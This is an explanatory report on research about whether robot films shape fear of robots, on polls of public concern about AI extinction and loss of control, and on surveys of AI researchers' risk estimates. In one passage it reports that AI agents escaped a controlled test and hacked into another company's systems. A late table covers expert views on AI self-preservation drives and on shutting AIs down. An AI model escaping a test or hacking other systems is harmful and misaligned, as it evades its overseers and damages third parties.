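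Older people showed a similar pattern. Sundar, Waddell and Jung (2016), in *The Hollywood robot syndrome*, asked 379 adults with an average age of 66 to name up to three films with robots. Those who recalled more films were less anxious about robots. According to Green's *Movies May Ease Fear of Robots, Study Finds*, the films participants named most often included *The Terminator* and *I, Robot* as well as *Star Wars* and *WALL-E*. Waddell was surprised that people who recalled more robots had better attitudes toward them, whatever the robots were like, although sympathetic and humanlike ones seemed to reduce anxiety most.

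Everyone in the survey recalled between one and three films, which is a narrow range to compare. Penn State, the researchers' university, reports that 160 of the 379 people recalled one film, 129 recalled two and 90 recalled three. A 70-year-old who can name three robot films may also have a sharper memory than one who can name only one, or may like new technology more, and either could make a robot less daunting.

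In another study described by Penn State, older people were comfortable with robots as helpers and butlers but worried about losing control of the social order to them. The researchers suggested that the media might contribute to this worry.

Banks repeated part of the design with 410 American adults, chosen to roughly match the national population. Participants named as many fictional robots as they could, then watched a video of a real talking humanoid and rated how much they trusted it and whether they would work with it. The number of robots they had recalled did not predict their ratings. However, the published degrees of freedom, which depend on how many people a test includes, imply that this one covered only 49 of the 410 participants, too few to rule out a modest link.

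In a test of about 400 people, those who remembered fictional robots as good and sympathetic tended to trust a real robot more. The link was weak, with the two sets of ratings sharing about 7 percent of their variance. The direction of influence is also unclear, because people who are inclined to like robots may feel sorry for fictional ones too.

The survey by Horstmann and Krämer is the main evidence that hostile film robots affect people's fear of robots. They used respondents' ratings to sort the film characters into nine negative ones, including HAL and the T-800, and eight positive ones, including WALL-E. People who knew more of the negative characters agreed more strongly that robots would become a threat (standardised coefficient 0.28). Each additional negative character went with a rise of 0.08 points on the five-point scale, so someone who knew all nine would score about 0.7 points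 higher than someone who knew none. But knowing more of them did not go with greater general anxiety about humanoid robots.

This result needs some caution because Horstmann and Krämer turned to this analysis after a more ambitious model failed to fit the data, and all their predictors together explained less than 6 percent of the variation in belief in a robot threat. The average respondent leaned towards disagreeing with the statements. The statements also came from science fiction plots, so people who knew those plots may have agreed more readily because the statements were familiar.

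### How self-selection can mislead

Riek and colleagues warn that people who enjoy science fiction films are probably already interested in technology. Suppose 80 of 100 technology enthusiasts have seen many robot films, compared with 20 of 100 other people. Suppose also that the films have no effect on fear, and that 20 percent of the enthusiasts and 50 percent of the others are afraid of robots. Then 26 of the 100 people who have seen many robot films would be afraid, compared with 44 of the 100 who have not.

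Suppose first that films have no effect. Of the 100 people who have seen many films, 16 enthusiasts and 10 others are afraid, which makes 26. Of the 100 who have seen few, 4 enthusiasts and 40 others are afraid, which makes 44. A survey would find that film-watchers were much less afraid, and a newspaper might report that robot films calm people down. Now suppose that films do frighten some of the people who watch a lot of them:

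| Real effect of seeing many films (invented) | Afraid, of 100 who saw many | Afraid, of 100 who saw few | What a survey would suggest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 26 | 44 | Films calm people |
| 10 more in every 100 afraid | 36 | 44 | Films calm people |
| 18 more in every 100 afraid | 44 | 44 | Films make no difference |

Self-selection can therefore produce a correlation between watching robot films and fear of robots even if the films have no effect. If the films do make people more afraid, self-selection can hide the correlation or even reverse it. It could also make the effect look larger than it is, if people who already worry about robots seek out films that match their worries.

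A researcher who knew who the enthusiasts were could find the real effect by comparing them only with one another, and doing the same for everyone else. Horstmann and Krämer did something similar when they added people's liking for technology and confidence in using it to their analysis. Without these factors, people who knew more friendly film robots were significantly less anxious in general (a coefficient of −0.16). With them, the coefficient shrank to −0.11 and was no longer statistically significant by the usual standard. We would expect this if part of the apparent calming effect came from technology fans knowing more film robots.

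The link between knowing hostile robots and expecting a threat barely changed, from 0.27 to 0.28, so liking technology doesn't seem to explain it. Something the survey didn't measure could still explain it. For example, people who already distrust robots may remember hostile ones better.

Age and education could also distort such comparisons. Vicsek and Pinter cite a 2017 study by Liang and Lee as evidence that younger and more educated people may be less afraid of AI. They also think young people have probably come across more dystopian stories than older people. Researchers who ignored age could therefore mistake young people's lower fear for an effect of the films.

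### Experiments with stories, films and reminders

In an experiment, researchers decide who reads a story, so fans can't choose their own group. In *Science fiction reduces the eeriness of android robots*, Mara and Appel (2015) had 75 people meet Telenoid, a humanlike robot. Beforehand, some read a short story about the robot, some read a factual leaflet and some read nothing. According to OnFiction (2015), a site about the psychology of fiction, those who read the story found Telenoid less eerie and more appealing than the other two groups did.

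The experiment was about the "uncanny valley", the idea that robots become unsettling when they look almost but not quite human. Eeriness is an immediate reaction to a particular machine, so someone who no longer finds Telenoid creepy might still expect robots to take over. But the experiment shows that fiction can make a robot easier to accept, and can do so better than a leaflet of facts.

Martina Mara, Markus Appel and two colleagues then tested the effect of a whole film. *Meaning Through Fiction* describes how they randomly assigned 56 students to watch one of two science fiction films from 2012. *Robot and Frank* is about an ageing jewel thief with mild dementia who becomes friends with his service robot. *Safety Not Guaranteed* is about journalists who interview the inventor of a time machine, and it does not involve robots. The students answered questions immediately after the film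 and again about two weeks later.

People who had seen *Robot and Frank* had a much clearer idea of what service robots could do for old people, scoring 1.00 point higher on a five-point scale immediately afterwards and 0.97 points higher later. They were hardly more willing to use such robots. The difference was 0.16 points immediately afterwards and 0.12 later, and neither was statistically significant. The sample was too small to settle much. Given the reported margin of error, the immediate effect on willingness could plausibly be anything from a drop of a third of a point to a rise of two thirds.

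Appel and colleagues put more weight on an indirect effect. The film gave students a clearer idea of the robots, students with a clearer idea felt that robots fitted better with their principles and lives, and those students were more willing to use one. Multiplying the strengths of the three steps (1.00 × 0.38 × 0.79) gives a gain of 0.30 points. But random assignment rules out self-selection only for the first step, because students who felt that robots suited them may have differed from the rest before they saw either film.

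The indirect gain is also bigger than the whole difference between the groups, which was only 0.03 points. If we take the figures at face value, other routes must have lowered willingness by about 0.17 points. Appel and colleagues suggest that understanding a technology better can also put people off it. Most uprising films show a machine as the dangerous result of human arrogance, and Appel and colleagues acknowledge that such a film might have had worse effects than *Robot and Frank*.

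The closest experiment on hostile robots, published in 2018 by the political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter, was about autonomous weapons. They explain in Good Authority that they asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans what they thought of these weapons and which popular films and series they had seen, including several with killer robots. Half the respondents answered the film questions first, so the films were fresh in their minds when they were asked about the weapons. Young and Carpenter also tested whether calling the weapons "killer robots" changed people's answers.

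Neither the reminder nor the label had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. Carpenter also reported on the blog Duck of Minerva that the label did not change how many people supported a campaign to ban the weapons. But people who had seen a lot of science fiction opposed the weapons more, and the keenest fans opposed them even more if they had answered the film questions first.

The fans chose what to watch, so their greater opposition could come from the films or from whatever made them fans. The effect of the reminder is better evidence, since the fans who got it should have been much like those who did not. It suggests that films had given the fans ideas about weapons that the questions then brought to mind. But the result comes from a small part of the sample, where chance findings are more common. A reminder is much weaker than two hours of film, so the lack of an effect on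 everyone else doesn't show that watching the films has no effect.

When people explained their fears in their own words, few mentioned science fiction. Young and Carpenter infer that Americans dislike autonomous weapons mainly because of the weapons themselves. They may well be right, but people don't always know where their ideas come from. In Budapest, eight students said science fiction had not influenced them, though seven of them had brought it up unprompted.

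There is clearer evidence that warnings about AI can raise concern. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), Hoes and Gilardi found that people who encountered narratives about existential risk became more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about the harm AI is already doing. This is evidence against the common complaint that talk of catastrophe distracts people from present problems, although such talk could still distract governments or funders. Narratives about existential risk are presented as claims about the real world, whereas viewers know that *The Terminator* is fiction.

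When an experiment finds no effect, the test may have been too weak to detect one. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) included a check for this. The study mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms changes people's views, and it questioned all participants before and after a reading session. One group read alarming articles about severe, large-scale risks from AI, to test whether a single session could change views at all. A similar check would help in studies of whether robot films make people more afraid.

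### Two presidents and their films

Journalists have reported that *WarGames* made Ronald Reagan worry about the security of military computers, and that a *Mission: Impossible* film added to Joe Biden's concern about AI. These are case reports about individuals, so they can't show what either president would have done without seeing the film. Presidents also have advisers, who may already be working on a problem and find that a film helps to get attention for it. People also enjoy repeating a story about a film changing history more than one about a series of briefings.

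Case reports can still show effects that surveys would miss, because an average over 1,000 respondents would barely change if films left most people unmoved but occasionally affected someone with the power to change policy. But neither case is about fear of robots. The danger in both films is a computer system connected to weapons, so the cases suggest at most that a film can draw attention to risks from software.

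### Why the results point in different directions

The studies differ in what they counted as exposure to films, and in what they asked people about afterwards:

| Study | Design | Exposure | Outcome | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Riek and colleagues | Survey, 287 people | Robot films seen | Negative attitudes (NARS) | Less negative |
| Sundar and colleagues | Survey, 379 older adults | Robot films recalled | Anxiety about robots | Less anxious |
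| Banks | Survey, 410 adults | Fictional robots recalled | Trust in a real robot | No clear link |
| Horstmann and Krämer | Survey, 433 adults | Hostile robots known | Belief in a robot threat | Stronger belief |
| Horstmann and Krämer | Survey, 433 adults | Hostile robots known | General anxiety | No clear link |
| Mara and Appel | Experiment, 75 people | Short story | Eeriness of one robot | Less eerie |
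| Appel and colleagues | Experiment, 56 students | Friendly-robot film | Willingness to use robots | No clear effect |
| Young and Carpenter | Survey experiment, 1,000 people | Reminder of films | Opposition to autonomous weapons | No overall effect; stronger among keen fans |

Much of the apparent disagreement arises because the studies measured different things. Riek et al. and Sundar et al. mostly measured how uneasy people felt about robots, while the one result linking films to more fear concerns a belief about the future. Someone who grew up on science fiction might enjoy meeting a robot and also think it quite possible that robots will rebel one day.

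The kind of film also matters, but a simple count ignores it. A person who has seen *WALL-E* and *Star Wars* gets the same score as one who has seen *The Terminator* and *2001*. If friendly robots reassure people and hostile ones alarm them, the two effects can cancel out in the total. Horstmann and Krämer separated friendly robots from hostile ones and found a link that a combined count might have hidden. Riek and colleagues also looked at films individually and found no such link for the hostile ones, but their scale combines several kinds of unease.

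Another difficulty is that hardly anyone is completely unexposed to the takeover story. "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it," one of the Budapest students said. Others knew the plot from internet jokes. Surveys compare people who have seen many films with people who have seen few, and if both groups have absorbed the same story from the surrounding culture, the comparison will miss most of its effect. This makes cultivation theory difficult to test, because it concerns messages that reach nearly everyone.

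The designs also support different conclusions. Interviews can show how people use films when they think about the future, but not how common this is. A single survey can show whether film-watching and fear are correlated in a particular group. It can't identify the cause unless the researchers have measured everything that makes film-watchers different, and they can rarely be sure they have. Random assignment avoids this problem, but the results apply only to the story people saw and the period over which the researchers followed them.

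Experiments are also a small part of the wider research on attitudes to AI. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 publications. Nearly 60 percent used surveys, 12.4 percent used survey experiments, and only 14 publications were specifically about robotics.

As with the theme-park show, researchers would learn more by comparing a robot film's audience with the audience of an equally violent film without robots than by surveying film fans again, especially if they asked about unease and takeover separately. The comparison still would not measure the effect of growing up with the robot-uprising story, because most people in both audiences would have known it since childhood.

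## How many people expect or fear a machine takeover?

In October 2026, a third of Americans told pollsters that the growth of AI carried a high risk of human extinction. In a poll released about two weeks earlier, nearly three quarters were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. The difference in wording probably explains most of the gap. Like nearly all recent poll questions on the subject, both were about AI, so neither measures how many people expect a robot uprising. When pollsters list several dangers, more people worry about hacking, lost jobs and misinformation than about extinction.

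### American polls since the summer of 2026

OpenAI disclosed in the summer of 2026 that its AI agents had escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company's systems. In September, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic publicly quit over fears that AI could wipe out humanity, and the Anthropic scientist Evan Hubinger put the chance of that within ten years at more than 10 percent. According to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, 69 percent of the 1,277 American adults in a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September had followed the news of AI companies calling for a slowdown.

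The research firm Public First surveyed 2,064 adults online for Politico from 13 to 15 September. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that 17 percent thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20 percent saw a significant risk and 26 percent a moderate one. The first two groups total 37 percent, but Politico included all three when it reported that 63 percent of Americans say AI could destroy humanity one day. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* repeated the claim.

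The 73 percent figure comes from Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September. It combines the 38 percent who were very concerned and the 35 percent who were somewhat concerned. The sample was 1,202 people, according to *Ankete göre ABD'lilerin yüzde 73'ü yapay zekanın insanlığı tehdit edebileceğinden endişe duyuyor*, a report in the Turkish newspaper Cumhuriyet.

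The lower figure, 33 percent, comes from a poll Ipsos ran for ABC News and the Washington Post from 9 to 13 October. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports a sample of 2,545 adults, although some questions went to only half of them.

All three polls asked about destruction or extinction, which is narrower than a takeover. An earlier survey of 1,770 American adults, conducted by the British polling firm YouGov for Yahoo News in October 2025, also asked about losing control of AI. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that 63 percent thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would become too advanced for humans to control, and 53 percent thought it likely that AI would destroy humanity. Some respondents evidently expected humanity to lose control of AI and survive.

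### How the wording changes the answer

Before the summer's events, the magazine The Argument asked 3,008 registered voters a similar question. Jain (2026) reports in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* that 27 percent called extinction from AI likely, about half the share who told Yahoo's pollsters that AI was likely to destroy humanity. Registered voters differ from adults in general, and some people might read "destroy humanity" as the ruin of civilisation while others read it as the death of everyone.

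| Poll of Americans | Date | Sample | Subject of the question | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| YouGov | April 2023 | 20,810 | Concern that AI will end the human race | 46% very or somewhat concerned |
| Yahoo News/YouGov | October 2025 | 1,770 | Likelihood that AI will destroy humanity | 53% very or somewhat likely |
| The Argument | May–June 2026 | 3,008 voters | Likelihood of extinction because of AI | 27% likely |
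| Politico/Public First | September 2026 | 2,064 | Risk that AI will destroy humanity | 63% moderate or higher |
| Quinnipiac | September 2026 | 1,202 | Concern that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
| ABC/Post/Ipsos | October 2026 | 2,545 | Risk of extinction from the growth of AI | 33% high |

The same person could count as fearful in two of the four polls and not in the other two, without changing her mind. A woman who puts the chance of AI ending humanity at 5 percent could reasonably tell Quinnipiac that she is somewhat concerned, and she might tell Politico's pollsters that the risk is moderate. But she would probably not describe the risk to Ipsos as high, and she would tell Yahoo's pollsters that the outcome was unlikely.

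The word "concerned" makes many of these poll results hard to interpret. In 2023 YouGov asked people how concerned they were about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race". A commenter in the online discussion *Don't worry, there's still time to polarize it* argued that the wording probably biased the results. Some respondents may take into account how unlikely they think extinction is when they report their concern. Others may report only how bad it would be, and almost everyone thinks human extinction would be bad.

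The research organisation Rethink Priorities (2023) polled 2,444 American adults that April, partly to repeat YouGov's work with different wording. It asked about the risk of extinction within 10 years and within 50 years. Time limits like these help separate how likely people think extinction is from when they expect it, and none of the 2026 questions on extinction gave one.

Some people also agree with statements that are hard to reconcile. Android Central (2025) reports that 61 percent of respondents in the Yahoo News survey thought it likely that "AI will continue to improve, but it will never surpass human intelligence". Since 53 percent thought AI was likely to destroy humanity, at least 14 percent must have called both statements likely. Both could be true, because a machine could do enormous damage without being more intelligent than people, though that scenario differs from the Skynet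 plot. Some respondents were probably agreeing with whatever sounded plausible at the time.

The share is lowest when people have to choose between AI and other disasters. In August 2025, YouGov (2025) asked 1,128 Americans to choose up to three things that were "the most likely to cause human extinction". Nuclear war came first with 55 percent, followed by climate change with 34 percent and a pandemic with 26 percent. When YouGov offered a list of causes in several Western countries, only 9 to 16 percent of people in each country put robots or AI in their top three, while 53 to 65 percent chose nuclear war. This method leaves out anyone who ranks AI fourth, however likely they think it is, so it understates how many people take the danger seriously. Counting people who are "somewhat concerned", on the other hand, overstates how many expect it to happen.

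King's College London (2026) surveyed 2,000 people aged 16 and over in the United Kingdom in April 2026, and 41 percent agreed with the statement "I am afraid of AI", though only 14 percent agreed strongly. The statement doesn't mention robots or extinction, so someone could agree with it because they fear losing their job, or over something as minor as having to talk to an automated helpline.

### Where extinction ranks among other worries

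Extinction came last of the five risks in the ABC poll:

| Possible result of the growth of AI | Americans who see a high risk |
| --- | --- |
| AI hacking secure computer systems | 73% |
| Elimination of many jobs | 65% |
| People losing the ability to decide things without AI | 62% |
| More economic inequality | 54% |
| Human extinction | 33% |

This is what we would expect if people judged likelihood sensibly, since extinction is the most extreme outcome on the list. It is more surprising that a third of them rated it a high risk, about the same share as the 34 percent who saw a big chance of AI making everyday tasks easier.

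Concerns ranked similarly in a YouGov survey about technology in general. In that survey, 84 percent of Americans were concerned about technology's effect on misinformation, 83 percent about privacy and 76 percent about government surveillance, while 41 percent were concerned that some technology would end the human race. That last figure was about the same, at 43 percent, among people who had worked in the technology industry.

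More people worry about AI taking jobs than about extinction, but they tend to fear for other people's jobs. In a March 2026 Quinnipiac phone poll of 1,397 adults, 70 percent expected AI to reduce job opportunities (Birnbaum, 2026, *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm*). Job replacement was again the main fear in a Pew Research poll described in TechRadar's *Over half of Americans are concerned about AI in daily life*. Yet when YouGov asked 1,110 Americans about their own work in late 2024, 72 percent were not concerned about losing their job or some of their hours to AI, according to MarketingProfs.

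Americans also worry more about people misusing AI than about AI acting alone. When Quinnipiac asked in September 2026 which concerned them more, 52 percent chose humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33 percent chose autonomous AI agents. In a poll the same month, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people, and even more worried about people using the models to do harm.

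Putting AI in charge of weapons, one premise of *The Terminator*, is unpopular even without the prospect of rebellion. In Quinnipiac's March poll, a slight majority opposed the military using AI to select targets, and 36 percent supported it. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,446 Americans in August 2025, 48 percent said the government should never let AI decide the targets of military strikes, and 24 percent would accept it, according to *ΗΠΑ*, a Greek news report from Liberal.gr.

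Even people who think extinction is likely seldom treat it as a political priority. In The Argument's poll, 27 percent of voters called it likely, but only 6 percent named AI as one of their two top issues. A quarter of all voters called extinction likely without naming AI, which leaves about 2 percent who did both. Some may expect extinction only in the distant future or think that voting can't prevent it, and others may not really believe the answer they gave. A commenter in the same online discussion about YouGov's wording compared this to climate change, where over half of young people in one survey thought humanity was doomed, but European green parties had not surged.

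When asked directly in a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, about eight in ten American adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). About as many wanted it to protect workers. But "human control" could mean preventing a takeover or having a person check a loan decision, and respondents didn't have to give up anything to agree.

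### Has concern grown?

Our World in Data, which publishes charts of long-run trends, notes that comparable opinion data on AI over long periods is rare. Most surveys measure opinion at a single point in time, and a change in wording between surveys can easily look like a change in opinion.

One of the few questions YouGov has repeated is how concerned Americans are that AI will end the human race. In April 2023, 46 percent were very or somewhat concerned. By the end of 2024, that had fallen to 36 percent, although it was 49 percent among people who said they knew a great deal about AI. Concern rose again during 2025, according to YouGov (2025). The 2023 poll came soon after ChatGPT made AI a major news story, so the fall may reflect fading novelty, but the polls can't confirm that.

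Concern has since grown among liberals but not among conservatives. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 61 percent in September 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45 to 44 percent. Other polls from that autumn also show a political divide. In the ABC poll, 40 percent of Democrats and 24 percent of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans considered the risks of AI very serious. In the Politico poll, however, 17 percent on each side thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity.

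It is harder to tell whether the summer's incidents changed anyone's mind. Quinnipiac has asked three times whether AI will do more harm than good in people's daily lives. The share answering "more harm" rose 11 points between April 2025 and March 2026, before the incidents, to 55 percent, and was 53 percent in September. In Reuters/Ipsos polls, the share who thought AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36 to 39 percent between August and September 2026, but a sample of 1,277 has a margin of error of almost three points, so that could be chance. Neither question mentions extinction or loss of control, and people could have become more afraid of a takeover without changing their view of AI in daily life.

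### Robots, and differences between countries

Polls about AI are a poor substitute for polls about robots. The Western poll on causes of extinction listed robots and AI as a single option, so the 9 to 16 percent who chose it can't be divided between the two. YouGov regularly asks Americans whether robots will ever surpass human intelligence, but people who say yes don't necessarily expect a takeover, since a more intelligent robot could still obey humans.

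Before the age of chatbots, people wrote about robots in mostly friendly terms. *Public vs Media Opinion on Robots* (Javaheri, Moghadamnejad and colleagues, 2019) scored the wording of 37,807 tweets and thousands of news articles as positive or negative, then grouped texts with similar scores. Only one of the six groups of tweets was negative, and it contained 10 percent of the tweets. Twitter users are not a representative sample, and software that counts positive words can miss sarcasm. The study is some evidence that people didn't generally dread robots in 2018, but weaker evidence of how many expected an uprising.

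Javaheri and colleagues also cite research in which the average European thought very positively of robots, especially in manufacturing and security, but less so in healthcare and child care. Those answers concern where robots should work. People may not want a robot looking after a baby because they expect it to do the job badly, rather than because they fear a takeover.

Differences in question wording also make it hard to compare AI fears between countries. In Russia, the polling group Russian Field and the science site Naked Science asked 1,800 adults online in November 2026 whether fears of AI escaping human control were justified or exaggerated. Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ* (2026) reports that 18 percent called them definitely justified and 41 percent mostly justified, while 31 percent called them exaggerated. The newspaper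 puts the total who called them justified at over 60 percent, but its figures add up to 59. That is close to the 63 percent of Americans who thought in 2025 that AI would probably become uncontrollable, but the Russian question is easier to agree with because a fear can be justified even if the event is unlikely.

The age pattern may differ between Russia and the United States. In Russia, 49 percent of people under 30 thought the fears were justified, compared with 68 percent of those over 60. In the AP-NORC poll, Americans under 30 were more concerned about the speed of AI's development than those aged 60 or older. The polls asked different questions, but a difference in wording is more likely to raise or lower everyone's answers than to reverse the order of the age groups. A single explanation, such as young people having grown up with more dystopian films, would not easily explain both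 results.

People in Japan are often said to be less afraid of robots than people in the West. Javaheri and colleagues cite one study that supports this, in which Western respondents tended to see robots as harmful and as a challenge to what makes humans special, while Japanese respondents did not. In another study they cite, people in Japan and South Korea were more open than Spaniards to buying a robot tutor, but also expected more of it. Neither study measured how likely people think a takeover is.

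The research is also limited. Of the publications that Biały and colleagues reviewed, about 71 (28.3 percent) covered the United States and about 15 (6 percent) covered Japan. Almost no studies examined how people see artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human abilities. To test the claim, pollsters would need to ask representative samples in both countries the same questions, with separate questions about comfort with robots and belief in a takeover. For now, there is some evidence that Japanese people are more comfortable with robots, but very little that they are less likely to expect an uprising.

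### What a poll can't say about the source of a fear

Ron Theusch, a truck driver from Minnesota who spoke to reporters about the AP-NORC poll, brought up *The Terminator* himself, saying, "People relate to that." But his main concern about AI was losing his job to self-driving trucks. A pollster who recorded only that he was worried could not tell whether the worry came from the film, the trucks or the news. Even his own account doesn't prove where it came from, because people may mention a famous film to explain a fear they already had.

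Between 2023 and 2026, concern about AI ending humanity rose by 19 points among liberals and hardly moved among conservatives. Both groups have been exposed to much the same robot films for decades, so films probably don't explain the difference unless liberals had recently begun watching very different ones. Political leaders are a more likely cause, since Donald Trump called the warnings about AI a "hoax". Some people who worry about AI may also have started to call themselves liberal. Films could still have given both groups their picture of a takeover, but it would take experiments to find out how much that picture adds to the fear.

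## What surveys of researchers show, and how large the gap is

Many AI researchers take the possibility of a takeover seriously, though most think it unlikely. In a large survey from December 2024, the typical respondent gave a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power. Roboticists have answered questions about jobs and the pace of progress, but the largest surveys on extinction recruited AI researchers. The size and direction of the gap between researchers and the public depend on the question. Where both groups have answered the same question, the public has been more alarmed on some questions and less alarmed on others.

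### Who answered

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 round, which invited people who had published the year before at five AI conferences or in one AI journal. The invitation reached 18,459 working email addresses, and 2,778 people answered, a response rate of 15 percent. Some roboticists publish in these six venues, but none of the venues specialises in robotics, so the answers can't be taken to represent the views of people who build robots.

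AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the next round, from December 2024 but published only in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian news site, reports that AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 replies (about 10 percent) before removing people it had invited by mistake. AI Impacts thinks researchers at the leading AI companies are underrepresented because those companies now publish less at the venues it recruits from. Employees of such companies gave some of the loudest warnings of 2026.

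The choice of sample can change a survey's result. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) asked people working on AI when machines would reach a high level of intelligence. The median answer was an even chance by 2040 to 2050 and a nine in ten chance by 2075. But *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (Walsh, 2017) points out that 72 of the 170 respondents came from a conference on artificial general intelligence. These respondents typically expected such machines sooner than the others did. The conference's delegates also replied at a higher rate, 64 percent compared with 31 percent of everyone invited.

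In 2016 Oren Etzioni surveyed 193 Fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence to see whether a different group would be more cautious. None of the 80 who replied expected superintelligence within ten years, 7.5 percent expected it in 10 to 25 years, 67.5 percent expected it later, and 25 percent said never. Etzioni published the results under the title "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity". According to Walsh, however, Etzioni had asked only when superintelligence would arrive. A Fellow could have answered "in more than 25 years" and still considered it a threat.

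### Why 5 percent and "at least one in ten" can both be right

In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues asked each researcher one of three questions about the worst outcome. All three described it as "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", so a takeover that left people alive would count.

| What the question asked about | Answers | Median | Mean |
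| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Future AI advances causing this outcome | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances causing it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causing it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

The question about control comes closest to the film plot. The median estimate for extinction through loss of control was twice as high as the median for extinction from AI advances in general. This is puzzling because losing control is only one of the ways in which AI could cause extinction, so it can't be more probable than all of them together. Different people answered each question, so no individual was inconsistent. Naming a cause may have made extinction easier to imagine.

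Depending on the question, between 41.2 and 51.4 percent of researchers gave a probability of at least 10 percent. One newspaper could therefore report that the typical AI researcher puts the risk at 5 percent, and another that more than four in ten put it at 10 percent or higher. Both would be right. The median is the middle answer when all the answers are lined up from lowest to highest, and it doesn't depend on how high the answers above it go. Suppose 100 researchers answered like this:

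| Probability given (invented) | Number of researchers |
| --- | --- |
| 0% | 20 |
| 1% | 20 |
| 5% | 19 |
| 10% | 15 |
| 20% | 12 |
| 80% | 14 |

The 50th and 51st answers are both 5 percent, so the median is 5 percent. But 41 people gave 10 percent or more. The mean is 16.25 percent because the 14 most pessimistic people contribute over 11 points of it. As in the real answers, most of the invented numbers are small and a minority are very large.

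Portfolio reports that the median answer to the general question rose from 5 percent in 2023 to 10 percent in 2024, while the mean rose only from 16.2 to 18.3 percent. The doubled median doesn't necessarily mean that researchers became twice as worried. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median can jump when only a few of them change their minds. If ten of the invented researchers moved from 5 to 10 percent, the median would double while the mean rose by half a point.

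When AI Impacts combined the three versions of the question in 2024, 51 percent of researchers gave at least a 10 percent chance, and 26 percent gave at least 25 percent. The other 74 percent put the chance below 25 percent.

Each person answered only one version, but the three groups in 2023 add up to 2,637 people, or 95 percent of everyone who took part. AI Impacts' *FAQ* adds that everyone who completed the survey also had to say how likely they thought "extremely bad outcomes" were, with extinction as the example. The median answer was also 5 percent.

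### How reliable the estimates are

With a response rate of 10 or 15 percent, the people who answered may differ from those who didn't. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher, told Scientific American for its article *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that she ignored her invitation, as she generally does with extra work from strangers. She suspects that such surveys attract junior people and people keen to have their say. Grace and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by describing the survey vaguely in the invitation and offering a $50 reward. They also checked some of the answers for signs of bias and found none that would change the results much.

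The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich made a more basic objection in the same article, saying he doubts that most respondents analyze the risk carefully before giving a number. Grace and colleagues largely accept this, noting that AI researchers aren't trained forecasters and that small changes in wording change the answers a lot. Respondents asked for the year by which machines would have a given chance of beating people at every task put an even chance 17 years away. Others were asked for the chance for particular years, and their answers put it 34 years away.

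Risk estimates may be even more sensitive to wording. Grace and colleagues cite a study in which college graduates estimated the size of existential risks from AI. Participants gave much lower estimates after seeing the odds of some rare events, and the different ways of asking produced answers almost a million times apart. The effect may be smaller for AI researchers, who are more used to numbers, but the difference between 5 and 10 percent is still not a reliable measurement.

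Another group of specialists gave lower figures for a less extreme disaster. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a regular panel of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, whom *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes as people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. In May and June 2026, the institute asked the panel about an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's people within five years. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert put the chance by 2100 at 2 percent if AI progresses slowly and 10 percent if it progresses rapidly.

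Killing a tenth of humanity is a much lower threshold than killing everyone, so these experts seem less worried than the AI Impacts sample. But AI Impacts also counted permanent disempowerment, which need not kill anyone, and its general question had no deadline. The surveys are good evidence that many specialists don't dismiss the danger, but poor evidence for any particular estimate of it.

### Why researchers disagree with one another

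For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), Severin Field asked specialists about the assumptions behind the risk. He emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and 111 took part, about 10 percent. They rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Several statements correspond to assumptions in the *Terminator* plot:

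| Statement (shortened) | Agree | Mean, academics | Mean, industry | Mean, safety researchers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 3.09 | 3.50 | 2.57 |
| Drives for self-preservation will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.35 | 3.36 | 3.71 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 2.93 | 2.71 | 1.29 |
| Human-level AI is too far away to worry about | 42% | 3.18 | 2.93 | 1.86 |
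| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% | 3.27 | 3.57 | 1.57 |
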